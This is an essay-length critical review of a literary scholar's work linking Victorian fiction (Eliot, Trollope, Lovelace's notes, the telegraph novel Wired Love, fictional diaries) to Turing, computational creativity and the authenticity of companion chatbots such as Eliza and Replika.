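Ward's reply is partly that she never claims the Victorians thought they were making artificial intelligence: "they called it character". Novelists and engineers both had to work out how to make something that seems human, and one group's solutions can help explain the other's. She could add that the usual approach, analyzing a character like Dorothea with twentieth-century psychology, also uses ideas that Eliot did not have, and applies them to someone who has no mind to analyze. A character is arguably more like a machine built to seem human than like a patient.

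This is a good defense of the comparison as a comparison. In *Digital Victorians*, Fyfe (2024) defends a related practice in similar terms, arguing that critics can recognize digital media in the Victorian past without having to celebrate the present or exclude other kinds of history.

The Victorians had their own theories of mechanical minds, which is a more serious difficulty for Ward. In the 1870s the biologist Thomas Huxley argued that humans are conscious automata, whose awareness has no more effect on their actions than a steam whistle has on the engine. In 1879 George Eliot published a comic dialogue in which one speaker fears that machines will learn to repair and reproduce themselves and, free of consciousness, drive humanity out. Small (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence*, thinks Eliot was parodying the way people argue about the future, and warns against treating the piece as a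 forecast of technology. Either way, educated readers of the time could already compare minds with machines. This makes Ward's project look less strange, but it also raises the question of why she needs Turing.

Other critics do not rely on him. According to BSLS's *Brilmyer, S. Pearl, The Science of Character*, S. Pearl Brilmyer also moves late-Victorian character away from interiority, but uses materialist ideas such as plasticity and impulsiveness to do so, in novelists including Eliot and Hardy. That approach is much less likely to be anachronistic.

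Unlike Huxley, who wanted to know what people are, Turing offers a theory of seeming, which explains how an observer decides that something is a person. A novelist has to solve that problem on every page, so Ward's choice of machines seems to me justified here.

Her historical claim is less secure. She writes that early AI bears "traces" of realist characters and calls the mid-century machines an afterlife of Victorian ideas. Two solutions to the same problem can be alike without one coming from the other, so the claim needs evidence about what the engineers read.

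Turing's paper refers a little to Victorian fiction. Its bibliography includes Samuel Butler's satire *Erewhon* (1872), which has chapters on the evolution of machines. To show how a machine might convince an examiner that it understands poetry, Turing has the two discuss whether Mr. Pickwick would mind being compared to a winter's day. This is only one joke, and any educated Englishman of 1950 might have made it, but Forster had described Pickwick as "no thicker than a gramophone record" when seen from the side.

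## Writing on AI narratives and chatbots

In his 1950 paper, Turing tries to answer an objection that he credits to Ada Lovelace, who in 1843 published long notes on Charles Babbage's design for a mechanical computer. As usually stated, the objection is that a machine can't be intelligent or creative because it only does what its programmers tell it to do. Ward argues in "Victorian Fictions of Computational Creativity" that this argument should not be named after Lovelace.

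The piece is a chapter in *AI Narratives* (2020), an Oxford University Press collection on stories about intelligent machines from Homer onward. It falls between a chapter on artificial voices in the eighteenth century and one on modernism and robots.

### Whether a machine can create

Babbage's machine, the Analytical Engine, would have kept numbers in a "store", worked on them in a "mill" and taken its instructions from punched cards. He never built it. Lovelace explained step by step how it could calculate a difficult series of numbers in the last and longest of her notes. In the same note she wrote that the engine "has no pretensions whatever to originate anything", the line Turing quotes.

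According to the abstract on ScienceGate's *AI Narratives*, Ward calls the "Lovelace objection" a misnomer and finds in the 1843 notes "a much more nuanced understanding of human–machine collaboration". Lovelace's text supports this reading. Soon after the famous line, Lovelace predicts that people will learn more about mathematics by rearranging it into a form the engine can use. Elsewhere she suggests that the engine might compose elaborate music if someone could express the rules of harmony in suitable symbols.

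Other scholars had already defended Lovelace on similar grounds, and Turing was gentler with her than the later slogan suggests. He thought she had no evidence in 1843 that a machine could think for itself, but he did not think she had proved it impossible. Ward's complaint therefore applies better to people who repeat the objection today than to Turing.

Ward's contribution is to set Lovelace's notes among Victorian debates about originality in realist novels. She also looks at how Dickens and Trollope use what she calls "mechanicity". Trollope is an obvious choice, since he describes in his autobiography how he wrote with his watch in front of him and required 250 words from himself every quarter of an hour. That admission hurt his reputation. One of Dickens's more original characters, the law clerk Wemmick in *Great Expectations*, is also one of his more mechanical. His mouth is so much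 like the slot of a postbox that he has a "mechanical appearance of smiling".

In a review of the collection, Henrickson (2020) quotes Ward's central argument. Ward says that people on both sides of the debate over computational creativity define what machines do by comparing it with what humans do. Some try to make programs imitate human artists, some have people evaluate the results, and some try to remove the human altogether. Ward thinks the Victorians offer another option, a creativity that belongs to neither the person nor the machine "but to their symbiosis". She ends by suggesting that machines may not need to become more human to be creative, and that humans could instead "recognize the creative capacities inherent in mechanicity".

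Ward thinks a machine can create in partnership with people. Henrickson finds this attempt to take machine creativity on its own terms a little cautious, and complains that nobody in the collection deals properly with the intellectual autonomy of machines. Ward could reply that autonomy is the wrong test, since Trollope, who worked to a watch, a publisher's contract and a fixed number of pages, did not have it either.

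This works well for a writer using a tool, but less well for a program that turns a one-sentence request into a finished story, because the requester contributes very little. Ward could point to all the people whose writing went into the program. But they are mostly strangers who never agreed to collaborate, so "symbiosis" seems to overstate the relationship.

### From Eliza to Replika

In 2024, Ward shifted from writing about creativity to writing about companionship. On May 27 she published an essay in Slate, "What Mark Zuckerberg Should Learn From 19th-Century Telegraph Operators". Three weeks later, the journal *Public Humanities* received a scholarly essay by Ward that also discusses Zuckerberg and the telegraph. It appeared in the journal's first volume, dated 2025.

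*Can Chatbots Be Authentic?* (Ward, 2024) opens with a list of the supposed qualities of Meta AI, the assistant that Meta added to Facebook, Instagram and Threads in April 2024. The list, which includes "kind", "loving" and "curious", comes from a Reddit post called "A Loving Chat with Meta's AI". Snapchat had released a similar bot a year earlier, and Replika and Character.AI already let people customize a companion's looks and background, but Meta's release was the widest so far.

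Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, had predicted that by the end of the decade many people would talk to AIs throughout the day. Some researchers went further and hoped that chatbots would give people personalized social support. Ward objects that in 2023 the US Surgeon General, Vivek Murthy, had named online interaction as a key cause of the "loneliness epidemic" these bots might relieve. She argues that Zuckerberg expects technology to fix "the very problems that it has created". Her objection is fair, though Murthy's report also discusses other causes, and talking to a chatbot is a different kind of online interaction from browsing other people's posts.

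Zuckerberg has since made a more ambitious prediction. In Axios' *In Meta's AI future, your friends are bots* (2025), he said that within about five years people scrolling through a feed will come across clips they can have a conversation with. Robbie Torney of Common Sense Media, a nonprofit that studies children's use of technology, replied that people give away more personal information the longer they chat with an AI "friend".

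Companies and researchers often assume that a chatbot will be an adequate companion once it is authentic enough. Ward therefore asks what "authentic" could mean for an artificial intelligence, and goes back to the first chatbot, Eliza, which Joseph Weizenbaum wrote at MIT in the mid-1960s. In its best-known script, which imitated a psychotherapist, the program searched each typed sentence for keywords and used a rule attached to the most important one to turn the sentence into a reply. Someone who typed that she was unhappy might be asked whether coming here would help her not to be unhappy. If the program found no keyword, it used a stock phrase such as "Please go on".

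Eliza had no model of unhappiness, yet some users felt that it understood them. The tendency to feel that a computer in conversation is human is named the Eliza effect after the program. Weizenbaum later recalled that his secretary, who had watched him work on the program for months, asked him to leave the room after a few exchanges so she could talk to it alone.

Sherry Turkle, a sociologist who studies how people relate to computers, called this a "crisis of authenticity". People had traditionally used the term "authentic relationship" only when everyone involved could feel trust, care and empathy. As Ward explains Turkle's argument, a program that only seems to feel these things can harm people in two ways. It exposes them to whoever controls the bot, whether a scammer, a company or a government. It also gives them a simulation in place of a relationship and makes them worse at forming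 real ones.

Much of the later research tries to perfect the simulation. In 2018 Mario Neururer and colleagues used interviews and an open-ended survey to ask experts from different fields what would make a messaging bot authentic. They concluded that such a bot "has to anthropomorphize in order to be authentic", and one interviewee wanted it to have a human persona that users could relate to. The other four parts of their definition are learning from experience, having a transparent purpose, advanced conversational behavior, and coherence.

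Iryna Pentina, Tyler Hancock and Tianling Xie (2023) studied Replika users through qualitative research and a survey. For them, authenticity is the expectation that a companion will "evolve in its own unique way" through conversations with a particular person. The companion doesn't have to talk like a human, as long as the user enjoys the exchange. Ward describes this kind of authenticity as "not a successful copy but a new original", and she clearly prefers it.

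The designs of the two studies weaken this contrast somewhat. Ward says that both rely on human users to rate authenticity, but the 2018 respondents were experts describing what a good bot would be like, while the 2023 respondents were users of a companion app. People who find their Replika hollow presumably stop using it. The studies are more like answers to two different questions than a new idea replacing an old one. The 2018 definition also includes a "transparent purpose", which is already close to Ward's own conclusion.

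Another problem with a bot that develops in its own way is that the company that owns it can change it. In February 2023 Replika's maker, Luka, restricted erotic conversation, and many users complained that a companion they had known for years had turned cold overnight. Whatever was unique about those bots depended on a company's settings, which was Turkle's first worry.

### *Wired Love* and the telegraph

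In both studies, people judge a bot's authenticity with expectations that are much older than chatbots. Ward argues that the Eliza effect worked in the 1960s only because users already accepted text without a voice or handwriting as a sign that someone was there. She traces this habit to the telegraph, which first let people hundreds of miles apart converse in real time. Newspapers soon warned about what would now be called catfishing.

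Her main example is Ella Cheever Thayer's *Wired Love* (1879), a popular novel about two young telegraph operators, Nathalie and Clem, who fall for each other by telegraph. Halfway through, a jealous operator who has been listening in on their line turns up unannounced at Nathalie's office and pretends to be Clem as a prank. He has bear grease in his hair, reeks of cheap cologne and winks at her, and she can't understand how he could have sent the messages she enjoyed so much. The real Clem later appears, as elegant as his prose, and the couple give up the telegraph for meeting in person. Thayer then prints the last lines in Morse code.

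Ward thinks the prank works only for readers who both distrust and enjoy the idea of intimacy without bodies. The happy ending leaves room for both feelings. Nathalie falls in love through language alone but ends up with a handsome man, so the reader never learns what she would have done if the greasy visitor had been the one writing to her.

Ward then turns from the telegraph to ordinary life. Drawing on Laura Otis, a scholar of literature and science, she argues that people have come to feel part of a network even when talking face to face. In her view, this leaves them with two beliefs that are in tension. The belief that true connection happens through language alone makes a chatbot seem human. The belief that all conversation is already somewhat mediated makes people in the same room feel distant and a chatbot feel less strange by comparison.

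This is a convincing way to think about chatbots, but it has a gap as history, because very few people in the nineteenth century chatted by telegraph. Customers handed a message to a clerk, and the recipient got a piece of paper. Only operators could flirt on the line, and even they were not entirely disembodied to each other, since an experienced operator could often recognize a colleague's "fist", the rhythm of their keying. Novels like *Wired Love* could have spread the operators' experience to everyone else. But by 1966 people also had decades of experience with telephones, typed letters and pen pals, so it is hard to tell how much the telegraph contributed.

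### What acknowledging artifice would change

In a brief conclusion, Ward argues that authenticity in AI relationships will be "an acknowledgment of the artifice of artificial intelligence", and so a new kind of relationship. It will not come from mimicking human relationships or from replacing people with bots one for one. She adds that much of the research on AI authenticity is business-oriented and studies trust in chatbots "to improve sales, not solve loneliness".

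She does not say who should acknowledge the artifice of AI relationships. It could be the bot, by reminding people what it is, the company, in how it designs and advertises the product, or the user. It is also unclear whether she is predicting this or demanding it, since she describes in the essay what authenticity "will" be, while in the abstract AI relationships "must" acknowledge their artifice.

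The best argument for her view comes from her own field. Readers of *Middlemarch* know that Dorothea does not exist and care about her anyway, and nobody thinks they have been cheated. People could perhaps become attached to a chatbot in the same way, provided that nobody pretends it is a person.

However, the history of Eliza suggests that knowing a chatbot is artificial has little effect on how people respond to it. Weizenbaum's secretary knew she was typing to a program, and almost everyone who pays for Replika knows it too. Turkle's second worry, that simulated relationships crowd out real ones, applies even when no one is fooled, because a person can spend every evening with a bot that always discloses that it is one.

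In *Cruel Companionship* (2025), James Muldoon and Jul Jeonghyun Parke argue that companion products exploit loneliness. If they are right, the problem lies more in the business than in the illusion. A company that earns more when lonely people stay longer has a reason to keep them talking, even if it is entirely open about the software. Readers, by contrast, can stay attached to Dorothea without paying for a subscription. Ward's remark about sales shows that she sees the commercial problem, but her conclusion addresses only the relationship.

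An earlier essay by Ward strengthens this objection. *'Keeping it Real' Has Lost its True Meaning*, first published in 2022 in The Washington Post's Made by History section and also carried by Bunk, traces how different groups have used the phrase "keeping it real". It does not discuss AI. Black DJs and bebop musicians of the 1940s and '50s performed their own experience as a form of resistance. By the 1980s, people in film were using the phrase for acting so good that the audience forgot it was acting. Rap in the 1990s combined the two meanings, which let in performers who could fake the experience. MC Ren attacked them in the 1995 single "Keep It Real".

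Her last example is Kaitlyn Bristowe, a television personality who posted an unglamorous photograph of herself on Instagram with a frank caption about depression and panic. The post got 138,000 likes, while her other posts at the time got 40,000 to 70,000. Ward concludes that the "unfiltered moment" was part of the brand, and that audiences should recognize that realness may be just entertainment. A chatbot company could likewise make openness about artifice part of its brand, since a companion that cheerfully admits it is only software may seem more trustworthy, and sell better, than one that doesn't.

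Common Sense Media surveyed 1,060 American teenagers in the spring of 2025 and found that 72% had used an AI companion at least once. Using one once doesn't amount to a relationship, and most of the teenage users said they spent more time with real friends than with bots. That is mildly reassuring about Turkle's fear of displacement, although it doesn't show how much time they would have spent with friends without the bots.

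The dangers Ward discusses in the essay are loneliness, manipulation and inflated hopes. She does not call for regulation or address whether advanced AI could escape human control.

According to an author note at the bookseller Schweitzer, Ward has also written for The Atlantic, Wired and the Los Angeles Review of Books about the Victorian antecedents of contemporary culture. The note also mentions work on technology and realism in the journal *New Literary History*. For Visible Magazine, she wrote about why people believe conspiracy theories, which she attributes in the title to "the (real) details". Realist novelists also rely on such details to persuade readers.

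### Fictional diaries and *Chatbots in Love*

In her most recent project, Ward looks for the origins of chatbot intimacy in the fictionalized diary. Iowa State University scheduled her lecture "The Romance of Technology" for October 15, 2026, as part of a symposium on constructed agents. According to the announcement, the fictionalized diary began in the eighteenth century as an intimate, feminine form that unfolds in real time, and its style still shapes how chatbots communicate.

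Samuel Richardson's *Pamela* (1740) is probably the best-known early book of this kind, though it starts as letters and only later becomes a journal. Pamela is a young servant whose employer is trying to seduce her, and she writes down events almost as they happen, sometimes breaking off because she hears him coming. The reader seems to have direct access to a frightened girl's private thoughts, but they were written by Richardson, a printer of about fifty.

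Ward's modern example is *Go Ask Alice* (1971), which was presented as the real diary of a fifteen-year-old drug user but was written by Beatrice Sparks, a Mormon mother. Ward sees in this tradition "a public fantasy masquerading as private feelings", which she also calls "a longstanding art of womanhood". She says this history rarely comes up in discussions of AI and helps explain why chatbots so often leave people "wanting more".

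The comparison fits how chatbots sound. Companion bots often confide, and they report feelings in the present tense as though these had just occurred to them. The comparison may also be easier to defend as history than Ward's claim about the telegraph, because developers train language models on enormous amounts of text, from which the models could pick up the style of old books. It is unclear how much of the style comes from diaries, since online forums, romance fiction and the companies' own instructions to their bots would all encourage it too. Chatbots also mostly answer their readers, which a diary doesn't do.

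Later editions of *Go Ask Alice* have carried a notice on the copyright page that the book is a work of fiction, but the cover still credits it to "Anonymous". A reader who misses the notice can still believe the frightened girl is real. If acknowledging artifice is to create a new kind of relationship, as Ward hopes, the acknowledgment will have to be much more prominent than this.

Iowa State University says that Ward is finishing a book of essays called *Chatbots in Love*, about how human desires for intimacy have "driven — and limited" the creation of AI. "Driven" is a claim about AI's builders as well as its users, and the evidence is mixed. Weizenbaum did not set out to make a companion, and his users' attachment to Eliza disturbed him so much that he became a critic of AI. Replika fits Ward's claim much better. Its founder, Eugenia Kuyda, had earlier built a chatbot from the text messages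 of a close friend who had died, because she wanted to talk to him again.
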